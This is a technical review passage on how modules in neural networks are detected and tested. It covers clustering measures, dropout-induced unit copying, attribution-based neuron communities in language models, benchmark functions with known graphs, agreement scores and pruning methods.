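Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. They trained nine networks with each of 30 regularization settings, which comprised nine strengths of the L2 penalty, seven of L1 and 14 dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.7. They discarded 21 networks with less than 80 per cent accuracy on test images, which left 249. They also analysed 500 untrained networks for reference. For every network, they clustered each hidden layer separately with each of the eight measures.

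They had written down four predictions, and all four were wrong to some degree. They expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many units, L2 to make little difference, L1 to raise Q by removing links between groups, and the different measures to agree. Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially with the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. L2 raised it somewhat, and L1 had a surprisingly weak effect.

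The number of clusters hardly changed as dropout increased. It was usually between two and six, much as in the untrained networks. Lange and colleagues concluded that Q had risen because the units within each cluster had become near-copies of one another. If dropout switches off one unit, a copy can still pass the information on.

Copies of units can raise Q without making a network more modular. Suppose four units form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.6 within each pair and 0.2 between units from different pairs. Splitting them into the two pairs gives a Q of 0.10. If the units in each pair become exact copies and nothing else changes, Q rises to 0.21, although the modules are the same and the task is divided no more cleanly. Lange and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of increase has little to do with the common-sense meaning of "module".

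They inferred the copying from Q and the number of clusters, but other experiments support it:

- *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) describes networks that learned to imitate a target network with a single hidden unit. With dropout, the incoming weights of all the hidden units lined up along just two directions. Without it, they did not.
- Researchers trained networks on logic gates at four dropout rates for *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022). Dropout significantly increased the amount of information that several hidden units held in common.
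- A more recent experiment, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), used three tasks in which a network had to tell whether the number of 1s among four bits was odd or even. Dropout reduced the estimated number of distinct features in the hidden layer by up to half, with the sharpest drop in narrow networks. The proposed explanation is that copies take up room that other features could use, though the experiment did not test this directly.

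*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* found that dropout made weights easier to cluster. Copying may also explain this result, because copied units have similar incoming and outgoing weights. A high clustering score, whether computed from weights or activity, is therefore poor evidence that a network trained with dropout has separated the parts of its task.

### How far the measures disagree

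To compare the modules, Lange and colleagues used a score between 0 and 1 that is high if one grouping of the units predicts the other well. They compared only groupings of the same layer in the same network, so any difference had to come from the measures. On average, the upstream measures gave largely similar groupings, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. Normalizing made little difference.

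Agreement varied around these averages. With weak regularization, even the upstream measures agreed poorly with each other, but they agreed more as regularization became stronger. With a strong L1 penalty, the upstream groupings also agreed moderately with the downstream ones, but only if the downstream measures were not normalized.

The untrained networks also had a gap between upstream and downstream groupings, and training on MNIST narrowed it only slightly. A gap before training makes sense because an untrained network's incoming and outgoing weights are unrelated random numbers, so there is no particular reason for two units that receive similar signals to affect the same outputs.

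The downstream measures already agreed with each other before training, probably because both rely on the same derivatives of the outputs. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of real structure. The upstream measures agreed only after training, so their agreement at least reflects something the networks learned.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a much simpler case in which it is possible to work out what training could do. Their networks have one hidden layer and no activation function, so y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse changes the hidden activity but not the outputs. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden activity in the shape of an elephant while it still solved its task perfectly. The function that such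 a network computes can therefore be used to predict almost nothing about how its units will group.

The freedom shrinks if the sum of the squared weights is as small as possible, which is what an L2 penalty encourages. Braun and colleagues proved that the weights then have the form

W₁ = R√Λ Vᵀ and W₂ = U√Λ Rᵀ

Λ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and U, V and R each have orthonormal columns. For a network of this kind, input sensitivity depends only on W₁W₁ᵀ and output sensitivity only on W₂ᵀW₂. Both products equal RΛRᵀ, so the two measures give identical groupings. This result does not apply to the four-unit example above because its weights are larger than they need to be. Its squared weights total 8, while a network could compute the same sum and difference with a total of about 5.7.

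Upstream and downstream groupings can therefore coincide, at least in linear networks. But R can be any rotation, and different rotations put the units in different groups, so the two groupings could match perfectly within each of two runs while the modules differed between the runs. ReLU rules out most of these rotations because it acts on each unit separately. It may also make the two groupings differ. In Lange and colleagues' ReLU networks, a strong L2 penalty did not make them agree in the way the linear case would suggest.

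Their experiment could not show which measure finds the true parts, because there is no agreed list of parts for recognizing handwritten digits. They write that it is "not obvious whether MNIST admits a meaningful 'modular' solution". They expected the disagreement on other tasks too, but tested only this one.

### Activity and attribution in language models

Researchers have since applied both approaches to language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word in a text.

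In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used activity alone to sort the units of three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and a set of text samples into matching modules at the same time. Their method starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each unit and then each sample to the module that most improves a score, and repeats this until nothing moves. The score combines strong activity within modules with balanced module sizes. With ten modules in the smallest model, the method scored 12.0, against 7.9 for the best of five standard clustering methods. A higher score is expected, since only their method was built to maximize it. Like any upstream method, it can show that units are active on the same texts, but not that they affect the output in the same way.

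A direct comparison comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, and scored each unit on each text by attribution, an estimate of how much the unit contributed to the prediction:

attribution = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the unit's activity and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The first factor is upstream and the second is downstream. The method selects the five highest-scoring units in each layer, links units that appear together more often than chance would predict, and clusters the resulting graph.

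They then repeated the procedure with other scores. To judge the groups, they ran tests in which they switched off either a group or the other units in its layers, and counted the texts on which at least one group passed the tests.

| Score used to select units | Share of texts with a passing group |
|---|---|
| Activity × derivative | 9.9% |
| Derivative alone | 6.3% |
| Activity alone (three versions) | 2.5–2.7% |
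| Groups with their members shuffled | 2.9% |

Groups based on activity alone did no better than shuffled groups. However, the tests measure effects on the output, so the comparison favours downstream scores. The result shows that activity is a poor guide to which units jointly produce a prediction, but it could still be a good guide to which units respond to the same thing in the text.

Shilov and colleagues also found a group of units in a large model that could partly replace each other. The six units, each in a different layer, favour words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Removing any one hardly changed the predictions, but removing all six changed them a great deal. Another group copies a word from earlier in the text, and removing one particular unit from it was enough to disrupt the prediction.

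A third approach requires both kinds of similarity. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues described each unit by two profiles, one for how much each input word contributes to the unit's activity and one for how much the unit contributes to each candidate next word. Two units have an input similarity a and an output similarity b, with negative values set to zero. Their combined similarity is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is zero if either a or b is zero. In the four-unit example, this would make every pair dissimilar and leave four separate units. An ordinary average would give 0.5 to each pair that shares an input or an output, and the upstream and downstream groupings would tie with a Q of 0.

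Arora and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because they often saw units that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. Lange and colleagues' measures ignore signs, so they could put such units in one module. On questions about state capitals, with 64 clusters, 0.0 per cent of the pairs that shared a cluster had entirely opposite effects. With simpler methods that joined the two profiles end to end, the share was between 10 and 23 per cent. The result also depended on normalizing the Laplacian during clustering. Without that step, the harmonic mean's share was 11.7 per cent.

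How much the two views differ may also depend on depth in the network. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models, looking at features (directions of activity that a separate network had learned to pick out) instead of single units. They scored how well the words associated with each feature matched the words that activate it, and how strongly the feature promoted those words in the output. Few features scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, features tended to match the input and had almost no direct effect on the output, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. Features in between scored low on both, so neither score explains what they do. Parts of a calculation several steps from both the input and the output may be hard to identify from what activates them or what they directly affect.

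## Test functions whose parts are known

A task with known intermediate steps can help show which grouping of units is right. Researchers have built such tasks from logic gates, tiny images and, most recently, smooth functions of continuous variables.

### Boolean functions

Patil and colleagues chose their gates because earlier work had shown that the units of a network can learn them. For inputs of 0 and 1, one ReLU unit is enough in each of these cases:

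| Operation | ReLU unit |
|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
| x₁ AND NOT x₂ | max(0, x₁ − x₂) |
| NOT (x₁ OR x₂) | max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) |

A negated link corresponds to a negative weight. The last unit outputs the opposite of OR, which the next layer can reverse with another negative weight. The identity gate can carry a result past a level of the graph or give several outputs the same value. AND, OR and negation can express any Boolean function, so these gates do not limit the tasks.

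Patil and colleagues added fresh noise from the normal distribution N(0, 0.1) to the truth table in each training iteration, so that a short table gave the network many slightly different examples. The clean rows cover every possible input, so a network that gets them all right has learned the whole function. If a clustering method then misses a sub-function, incomplete learning can't be the reason.

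The tests of this method use four function graphs. The first has input-separable sub-functions, the second has a reused sub-function, and the third has sub-functions that are both input-separable and reused. The fourth is a control in which every node has strong links to all the others, so the right answer is a single module. Without the control, a method that always splits the units into groups could look better than it is.

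Their graph for studying reuse has four inputs and 16 outputs. Three gates depend on all four inputs, two further gates use the results of those three, and each of these two feeds eight outputs. The repeated outputs change which graph has the fewest links. If each of the two later gates takes all three earlier results as input, keeping the two gates requires 22 links, 6 into them and 16 out of them. Connecting the outputs directly to the three earlier gates requires 48. With only one output per later gate, however, keeping the two gates requires 8 links and leaving them out requires 6, so a network pruned to the fewest possible links would leave them out.

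In other graphs, Patil and colleagues varied how many inputs two sub-functions share. Each sub-function has four inputs, and the overlap ranges from none to all four, so the total number of inputs falls from eight to four. This varies the degree of input separability and shows how much overlap a method can tolerate.

### The retina task

Kashtan and Alon (2005) used an older test to study how modular networks might evolve, as did Clune, Mouret and Lipson in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013). A network receives eight black or white pixels, four on the left and four on the right, as if from a tiny retina. Certain patterns on each side count as an "object", and these patterns differ slightly between the sides. The network must detect whether both sides contain an object or, in another version, whether at least one side does.

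Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019), in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, used the first version and counted 8 of the 16 possible patterns on each side as objects. The right answer is therefore "yes" for 64 of the 256 possible images. With the same objects, it would be "yes" for 192 images in the second version.

The task divides unusually clearly into parts. Suppose that only one bit passes from the left half to the rest of the network. When there is an object on the right, the answer to the first version of the task depends on whether there is also one on the left. The bit must therefore differ between every left-hand pattern that is an object and every one that is not, so it must be either the answer to the question about the left side or the opposite of that answer. Different arrangements of gates can still compute this bit.

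However, a network can pass on more than one bit, and it can mix the two sides from the first layer. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of modularity score Q and connection cost, and found networks that solved the retina task perfectly across the whole range. Solving the task is therefore no evidence that a network has separated the two sides.

A control task chosen to be non-modular may still divide into parts. Clune and colleagues used the task of deciding whether any four of eight pixels were on, and considered it non-modular because the answer depends on all eight. But a network could count the pixels that are on in each side and add the two counts, which also divides the task into left and right parts. The main difference from the modular task is that each side has to pass on one of five counts instead of a yes or no.

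Ellefsen and colleagues used a better control, in which they randomly chose 64 of the 256 images to require a "yes", the same number as in the two-part task. Each of the 16 left-hand patterns then usually requires a "yes" with a different set of right-hand patterns, so a network can't summarize the left side in a few values.

Clune and colleagues also used two tasks with exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One task has five separate XORs, with ten inputs and five outputs. The other nests XORs inside one another and has eight inputs and two outputs. The separate XORs are easier to judge because each output depends on only two inputs, no matter how one draws the graph.

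### One function, many graphs

A function's truth table does not determine how a network computes it. A network can compute x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ by combining x₁ and x₂ first, x₁ and x₃ first, or x₂ and x₃ first, and each choice produces a different intermediate result. With two-input gates, there are 15 such groupings for four inputs and 135,135 for eight. A single ReLU unit can also compute the three-input AND as max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), without any intermediate result.

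XOR, which gave the second digit of each sum in the addition example, has at least two natural constructions:

- (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂)
- (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)

They give the same output by way of different intermediate results:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ AND NOT x₂ | NOT x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
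| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Economy can't settle which graph is the right one, because both constructions use three gates and six links. Networks can follow either route with two hidden units:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The first network computes the two intermediate results of the first construction exactly. In the second network, one unit computes AND, but the other outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is the number of true inputs and not quite OR. A researcher checking the units against the gates would have to decide whether to treat 2 as "true".

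How much this matters depends on the size of the parts a researcher is looking for. In a task with several separate XORs, both constructions put each XOR's two hidden units in the same module, so a method that finds the whole module is right either way. In the three-input AND, the choice of graph determines which two inputs belong together, so two correct networks can have different modules.

Patil and colleagues found that many of the runs that did not match the chosen graph had recovered another graph of the same function. Some of these alternatives needed two, four or six more links than the original, so one could call them inefficient. But when each output sub-function fed only one output, the function had several graphs with the same number of nodes and links, and the networks recovered more than one of them.

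The number of levels also matters. The graph for studying reuse has four levels, including the inputs and outputs. With only three, it becomes a dense graph with no separate parts, so a network with one hidden layer can't be expected to show the same parts as a deeper one.

Other mismatches are harder to explain. In some networks trained on two sub-functions that share all their inputs, Patil and colleagues found structures they could not interpret with any valid graph.

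### CSFRBench: continuous functions with a hidden graph

Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) introduced the newest set of test functions, CSFRBench, in October 2026 in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*. Its functions have continuous inputs and outputs. They mainly study how many examples a network needs to learn a function made of simple parts. The network receives only inputs and outputs, while the researchers keep the function's graph and intermediate values to examine the network afterwards.

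Most of the functions consist of small "local functions" with two inputs each. The main kind has the form

g(z₁, z₂) = ½[a₁(z₁) + a₂(z₂)] + √½ · b₁(z₁) b₂(z₂)

Here a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are randomly chosen sine curves, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The first term adds separate effects of the two inputs. In the second term, the effect of one input depends on the other. Each term contributes half the variance. A second kind of local function adds sine waves that mix the two inputs, without fixing how much of the variance comes from their interaction.

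Zhou and colleagues connect the local functions in five fixed layouts, and also in randomly sampled ones:

| Graph | Inputs | Local functions | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat modules | 8 | 4 | four separate pairs of inputs |
| Depth-4 tree | 8 | 7 | pairs, then pairs of pairs, up to one result |
| Reuse graph | 8 | 7 | four first-level results, two of them used twice |
| High-arity control | 8 | 1 | one function of all eight inputs |
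| Depth-5 tree | 16 | 15 | the same as the depth-4 tree, with one more level |
| Sampled graphs | 8 | 7 | three levels with random connections |

If a graph ends in several results, the output is their sum, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the reuse graph, the first level computes z₁ to z₄ from separate pairs of inputs. The second level combines z₁ with z₂, z₂ with z₃, and z₃ with z₄, so z₂ and z₃ are each used twice. The reuse graph has the same number of inputs and local functions as the depth-4 tree, but besides reuse, it differs in depth and in how it produces the output. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn that comparing the two does not isolate the effect of reuse.

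The sampled graphs make it harder to tailor a method to a few familiar layouts. The sampling procedure produced 354 different layouts in 4,096 trial draws, and a typical set of 32 contains about 30 different ones. Zhou and colleagues also drew the final test functions only after fixing the training methods, the range of settings to try and the statistical analysis.

For the control, they used a sum of 24 sine waves that mix all eight inputs, which a network of moderate size can learn accurately. An eight-input version of the formula above was hard to learn even for much larger networks, so poor results on it might reflect its difficulty rather than its lack of parts. They kept it as a separate stress test.

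No training set can cover every input of a continuous function, as one can for a truth table. On the depth-4 tree, ordinary networks had an average error of 0.63 over training sets of 512 to 32,768 examples, where always guessing the mean gives an error of 1. If such a network has no module for an intermediate step, it may not have learned that step.

Continuous values also increase the number of valid answers. A network can store 2z or z³ in place of an intermediate value z if later layers undo the change. It can add the three results of the reuse graph in any order. Zhou and colleagues note that several graphs can represent the same function, so the examples may not be enough to identify the one that produced them. They therefore use the graph as a reference for measuring agreement and do not require a network to recover it. This is fairer to a learner that sees only inputs and outputs.

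### Scoring a match

A match can mean that a method found the whole graph, one part of it, roughly the right groups, or most of the right links. Patil and colleagues used the first two criteria. Their basic tests required only one matching module, but some later tests required the whole hierarchy to match the graph for the network's depth. A network that had learned an alternative graph would fail the stricter test but could pass the looser one if it contained the right module.

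The looser rule accepts more alternative graphs, but it can also accept a network whose other modules are wrong. The recovery rate therefore depends on both the rule and the method.

Clune and colleagues applied two tests to networks evolved on the retina task. They split each network into the two clusters that gave the highest Q and checked whether the left and right inputs fell into different clusters. They also looked for a pair of units, one whose output always matched the correct answer for the left side and one that did the same for the right. Among networks evolved under a penalty for connections, 56 per cent passed the first test and 39 per cent the second. At least 17 per cent of these networks therefore passed the first test but not the second, which is the stronger evidence of modules. None of the networks evolved for performance alone passed either test.

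#### Agreement between groupings

The adjusted Rand index gives partial credit. It compares two groupings of the same units by counting the pairs of units that both groupings put together, then corrects for the number expected by chance:

ARI = (n − AB/T) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/T)

A is the number of pairs that are together in the true grouping, B is the number together in the detected grouping, n is the number together in both, and T is the total number of pairs. A perfect match scores 1, and random groupings with the same group sizes score 0 on average.

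Take six hidden units, where units 1 to 3 perform one sub-function and units 4 to 6 another. Suppose a method puts unit 3 in the wrong module and returns {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. There are T = 15 pairs, with A = 6, B = 7 and n = 4. The number expected by chance is 6 × 7/15 = 2.8, so

ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32

The table compares this result with others.

| Detected modules | Whole grouping correct | At least one sub-function found | ARI |
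|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | yes | yes | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6} | no | yes | 0.71 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5, 6} | no | no | 0.32 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | no | no | 0 |

If the true grouping is a single module, as in the controls, the index scores every wrong answer 0, whether the method splits off one unit or separates them all. The index also requires a correct label for every hidden unit, but a function graph labels only gates. A researcher first has to decide which units belong to which sub-function, and a unit that serves two of them needs a group of its own.

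Input units avoid the labelling problem because the task fixes their groups. Ellefsen and colleagues used the input units to measure how well their networks matched the retina task's left–right division. This choice is easy to defend, but it gives no direct information about the hidden units.

#### Agreement between links

A score called edge F1 compares the links of two graphs. Precision P is the share of detected links that are also in the target graph, and recall R is the share of target links that the method detected. The score combines them:

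F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A researcher has to match modules to the intermediate values in the graph before comparing links. To do this, Zhou and colleagues used a linear formula to try to predict each intermediate value from the activity of a module's units. They kept a possible match only if the module's units predicted the value better than at least 95 per cent of 200 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They then paired modules and intermediate values one to one. They traced links through unmatched modules and removed shortcuts, meaning direct links between two nodes that a longer path already connects.

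A network can compute the function perfectly and still get a lower score because its graph differs from the target graph. Suppose the target graph for a three-input AND computes a = x₁ AND x₂, then y = a AND x₃, but the network computes b = x₂ AND x₃, then y = b AND x₁. Each graph has four links. If b is matched to a, the graphs share two links, from x₂ to the intermediate result and from that result to y, so F1 is 0.5. If b is left unmatched, the network appears to have only three links, one from each input straight to y, and F1 falls to 0.29.

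The score also depends on which links are counted. Zhou and colleagues scored networks trained with LeWi, a method that learns which units to connect. On the reuse graph, the average F1 was 0.78 for all links but 0.61 for links that start at an intermediate value. Connecting the inputs correctly can raise the first figure even if the later steps do not match, so the second figure better shows whether the network combines intermediate results as the target graph does. Both figures also depend on the clustering rule that forms the modules. Zhou and colleagues found that other rules changed the scores on their trial functions, and they used one fixed rule for the reported results.

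## Why ordinary training hides the parts, and how pruning exposes them

A structural method can find sub-functions only if they leave a trace in the weights. Patil and colleagues therefore checked for such traces in dense networks, which keep all their links, before clustering any units. They used one function with two independent halves and another with reused gates. Most networks failed the check, even though they computed the functions perfectly.

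### The path-weight test

The graph of the function with independent halves has no path from one half to the other, but a dense network has equally many paths from every input to every output. Patil and colleagues therefore compared the strength of the paths. They multiplied the absolute weights along each path p, then added up the results for all the paths from input i to output j:

π(p) = |w₁| × |w₂| × … × |wₘ|

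π(i, j) = Σ π(p), over all paths p from i to j

If the network keeps the halves apart, π should be much smaller between halves than within them. Replacing every weight with its absolute value and multiplying the layers' weight matrices together gives the path totals without listing each path. A network with three hidden layers of 48 units has 110,592 paths for each input-output pair.

A tiny network shows how the test works and how it can mislead. The task is to copy x₁ to y₁ and x₃ to y₃ using two hidden units. With separate wiring, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₃, and each output copies one hidden unit. With mixed wiring, which appeared in the first example of a network without separate halves,

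h₁ = x₁ + x₃, h₂ = x₁ + 2x₃

y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂, y₃ = h₂ − h₁

| Input and output | Actual effect | π, separate wiring | π, mixed wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to y₁ | 1 | 1 | 1×2 + 1×1 = 3 |
| x₃ to y₃ | 1 | 1 | 1×1 + 2×1 = 3 |
| x₃ to y₁ | 0 | 0 | 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 |
| x₁ to y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1×1 + 1×1 = 2 |

Both networks give the right answers. In the mixed network, the average path weight is 3 both within and between the halves, so the test finds no separation. The strongest connection by this measure runs from x₃ to y₁, although x₃ has no effect on y₁.

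Patil and colleagues trained nine networks on the full function, with one to three hidden layers of 24, 36 or 48 units each. For each network, they ran two statistical tests, one for each pair of inputs. The null hypothesis was that the average path weight from the input pair is the same to both pairs of outputs, and the alternative was that it is lower to the outputs of the other half. All three networks with one hidden layer passed both tests, but none of the six deeper networks did.

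This result is not clear-cut, because each test compares only four path weights with four others and could easily miss a moderate difference. The deeper networks are also larger. The widest network with one hidden layer has 384 weights, while the narrowest with two has 768, so the number of weights could matter as much as the number of layers. Patil and colleagues took the result as a sign that networks with relatively few weights can acquire the right structure, which led them to try pruning.

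Some of the effect of depth may arise because a longer path has more chances to cross between halves. Suppose that in every layer the links between halves have 0.3 times the total strength of the links within a half. The path weight between halves is then 55 per cent of the path weight within them with one hidden layer, 73 per cent with two, and 84 per cent with three. A deep network can therefore look more mixed than a shallow one even if its individual layers are equally well separated.

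One advantage of π over the link strengths used for clustering is that it does not change when a ReLU unit is rescaled, because every path through the unit keeps the same product.

### Counting the units that carry the weight

Reuse needs a different test, because a reused result goes to many places. Patil and colleagues used the function with four inputs and 16 outputs, in which everything passes through three gates and then two. A network that follows this graph needs only three units in its first hidden layer and two in its second.

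For each hidden unit, the test adds up the path weights from that unit to all the outputs. It then counts how many units, starting with the largest totals, are needed to reach 90 per cent of the layer's path weight. The count is 22 if 24 units have equal totals, and 2 if two units share nearly all the path weight.

In dense networks with two hidden layers, the count stayed close to the full width of both layers and rose as they widened. The extra units were unnecessary, since a network with hidden layers of three and two units also learned the function well. Ordinary training had spread the computation, or at least the weights, across the available units.

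A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every example still adds to the count if its outgoing weights are large, because the count depends on weights rather than activity. Unlike the input-to-output measure, the count ignores incoming weights, so rescaling a unit changes it. A high count is therefore weaker evidence that many units share the work than a low count is that a few units do most of it, although even a low count could come from the scale of a few units.

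### How a dense network can do without separate wiring

Separate functions do not need separate wiring, partly because contributions along different paths can cancel. In the mixed network above, x₃ reaches y₁ through h₁ with a strength of 1×2 = 2 and through h₂ with a strength of 2×(−1) = −2, which add up to zero. The path-weight test uses absolute values, so it gets 2 + 2 = 4 instead.

Training can produce this kind of arrangement on at least some tasks. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied a ReLU network that receives an object and one of three contexts and has to give the object's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one, yet the network developed no context-specific hidden units.

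They showed that the network learns in the same way as a set of four linear pathways. One is always active, and each of the other three is active in two of the three contexts. All four write to all the outputs, including those that should be zero, and the other pathways learn to remove the resulting errors. A simplified case shows how this works for a property that should appear only in context 1, if the common pathway supplies just the average:

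| Context | Common pathway | Pathway A | Pathway B | Pathway C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | off | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | off | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | off | −2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Pathway B has the strongest effect of the four pathways, even though it is never active when the property is present. Removing any one pathway would make the answer wrong in at least two contexts.

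Jarvis and colleagues attribute the sharing to learning speed. A pathway that is active for more examples receives a stronger training signal. They showed that the shared arrangement lowers the loss faster than any other the network could implement, using a proof for all but the last two candidates and simulations to settle those. Sharing increased with the number of contexts, and with five contexts each contextual pathway was active in four. Sharing also persisted when they added a second hidden layer. The first layer then served every context, and the contextual pathways were still active in two out of three.

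This theory fits tasks whose parts share inputs, since every context uses the same objects. It does not directly predict that two halves with separate inputs will mix. Leftover weights may explain such mixing more simply. A dense network starts with random links between the halves. Once the effects of these links cancel or become too small to change an answer, little in the training objective removes the links except a small penalty on large weights.

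Redundant units are the other reason ordinary training hides the parts. If two units always have the same activity h, and their weights to a later unit are v₁ and v₂, they contribute (v₁ + v₂)h to that unit, so only the sum of the weights matters. The pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9) all have the same effect, but the first uses one unit and the others use two. The total absolute weight is 1 for the first two pairs and 19 for the last.

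*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) treats this as one case of a general problem. When one unit's activity is a weighted sum of the others', the outgoing weights can change without affecting the output. The same kind of freedom exists when several ReLU units are active on exactly the same examples, because they behave like a linear layer on those examples. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weights that play no part in the computation may obscure the structure of the rest.

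Networks have a lot of this spare capacity. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026) reports that repeated pruning and retraining removed up to 98 per cent of the links from small image classifiers with little loss of performance. Some of the removed links may have been in use before pruning, because retraining lets the remaining links take over their work.

The redundancy also seems to depend on how the network is built. *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization* (Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis, 2025) compared dense networks with networks built to match the known structure of a task. Reusing the same module in several places reduced redundancy and made the modules more specialized, and it helped most when data were scarce. That approach requires knowing the parts in advance, whereas pruning is meant for cases where they are unknown.

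### Pruning units

The pruning method in *Neural Sculpting* removes hidden units first and links afterwards. The unit stage works as follows:

1. Train the dense network and record its accuracy on the clean examples.
2. Give every hidden unit a score that estimates how much the loss would change without it.
3. Remove the units with the lowest scores, along with all their incoming and outgoing links. The number removed is a fixed percentage of the original number of units.
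4. Retrain the remaining network from its current weights, for as long as the original training and with the same schedule of learning rates.
5. If the network is at least as accurate as the dense one, keep it and remove another batch. If not, go back to the last network that was, and halve the size of the batch.
6. Stop when the batch would be smaller than one unit.

Suppose a network has 32 hidden units and could do the task with five but not with four. If the first batch is half the units, the search goes like this:

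| Batch size | Units left | Accuracy kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | yes |
| 16 | 0 | no, go back to 16 |
| 8 | 8 | yes |
| 8 | 0 | no, go back to 8 |
| 4 | 4 | no, go back to 8 |
| 2 | 6 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | no, go back to 6 |
| 1 | 5 | yes |
| 1 | 4 | no, go back to 5 and stop |

Pruning in large batches removes most of the surplus units quickly, and smaller batches are then used to find the point where no more can be removed. The researcher doesn't have to choose a final size in advance, which helps because nobody knows how many units an unfamiliar task needs. The search can still stop too early if it removes units that the remaining ones cannot replace. Patil and colleagues reduced this risk by trying a range of initial batch sizes and keeping the sparsest result.

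The score for a unit with activity a is its loss sensitivity:

S = |∂L/∂a × a|

The derivative ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the loss L changes with the unit's activity. Switching the unit off changes its activity by −a, so if this rate were constant, the change in loss would have size S.

The rate is not constant, so the score is only an estimate. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 to an output bit that should be 1, and one unit with an activity of 2 feeds this output through a weight of 1.5. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative is 1.5 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.15, which gives a score of 0.3. Removing the unit lowers the probability to about 0.31 and raises the loss by 1.07, more than three times the estimate. The method can tolerate such errors because it uses the scores only to rank the units, and it keeps a removal only if the network passes the accuracy check after retraining.

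Redundant units tend to rank near the bottom of the list, which helps pruning remove them. If two identical units share a job equally, each has half the score that a single unit doing the whole job would have. After pruning removes one, retraining can strengthen the other, which raises its score. A large batch may remove both at once, but if accuracy drops, the algorithm restores them and tries a smaller batch.

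All the hidden layers share one ranking, so the search determines how many units are left in each layer. Two layers that start with 24 units each may end up with quite different widths.

### Pruning links

The second stage repeats the same loop on the links of the narrowed network, scoring each link by the absolute value of its weight. At each step, the algorithm removes the lowest-scoring links across the whole network, retrains the rest, and checks the accuracy. If the accuracy check fails, it returns to the last acceptable network and halves the step size. It stops when a step would remove less than one link.

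A small weight is a reasonable sign that a link matters little, because changing the signal through it hardly affects the next unit's sum. But a small weight on a very active unit can matter more than a large weight on a barely active one. As with pruning units, retraining and the accuracy check catch the worst mistakes.

Pruning also deals with cancellation, though less directly. The mixed network that copies x₁ and x₃ uses all eight of its links, and removing any one breaks the computation. If retraining then shifts the remaining weights, the network can reach the separate wiring, which needs only four links. Any links still left between the halves can then be removed without harming the computation.

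So the final network may compute the function differently from the dense network. This matters little for finding the parts of the task, which was Patil and colleagues' goal. But a pruned and retrained network is only indirect evidence of how the original dense network works.

### Why units come first

Patil and colleagues first tried pruning links alone, which was enough to expose the parts when the function had independent halves. The path weight between halves fell well below the path weight within them, and the pruned networks passed both statistical tests at every depth they tried.

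On the function with reused gates, the 90 per cent count for the second hidden layer fell to two in most runs, matching the two gates that feed the outputs. The count for the first hidden layer also fell a lot, but it did not reach three.

The three gates in the first level differ from the two in the second in how densely they connect to the levels before and after them. Each of the three takes all four inputs and feeds both later gates, which makes six links per gate and 18 in total. Six units with two inputs and one output each would also use 18 links. Whether those six could compute the same results depends on the gates, but a rule that only counts links would not favor the three units over the six.

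Patil and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the early rounds, when link pruning on a wide network removes some links from every unit. After a few rounds, there may be no unit with enough links left to act as a gate that depends on all four inputs, so the network has to build these results from several sparser units. Patil and colleagues add that very wide layers may contribute to the problem, since nothing in the procedure rewards using fewer units.

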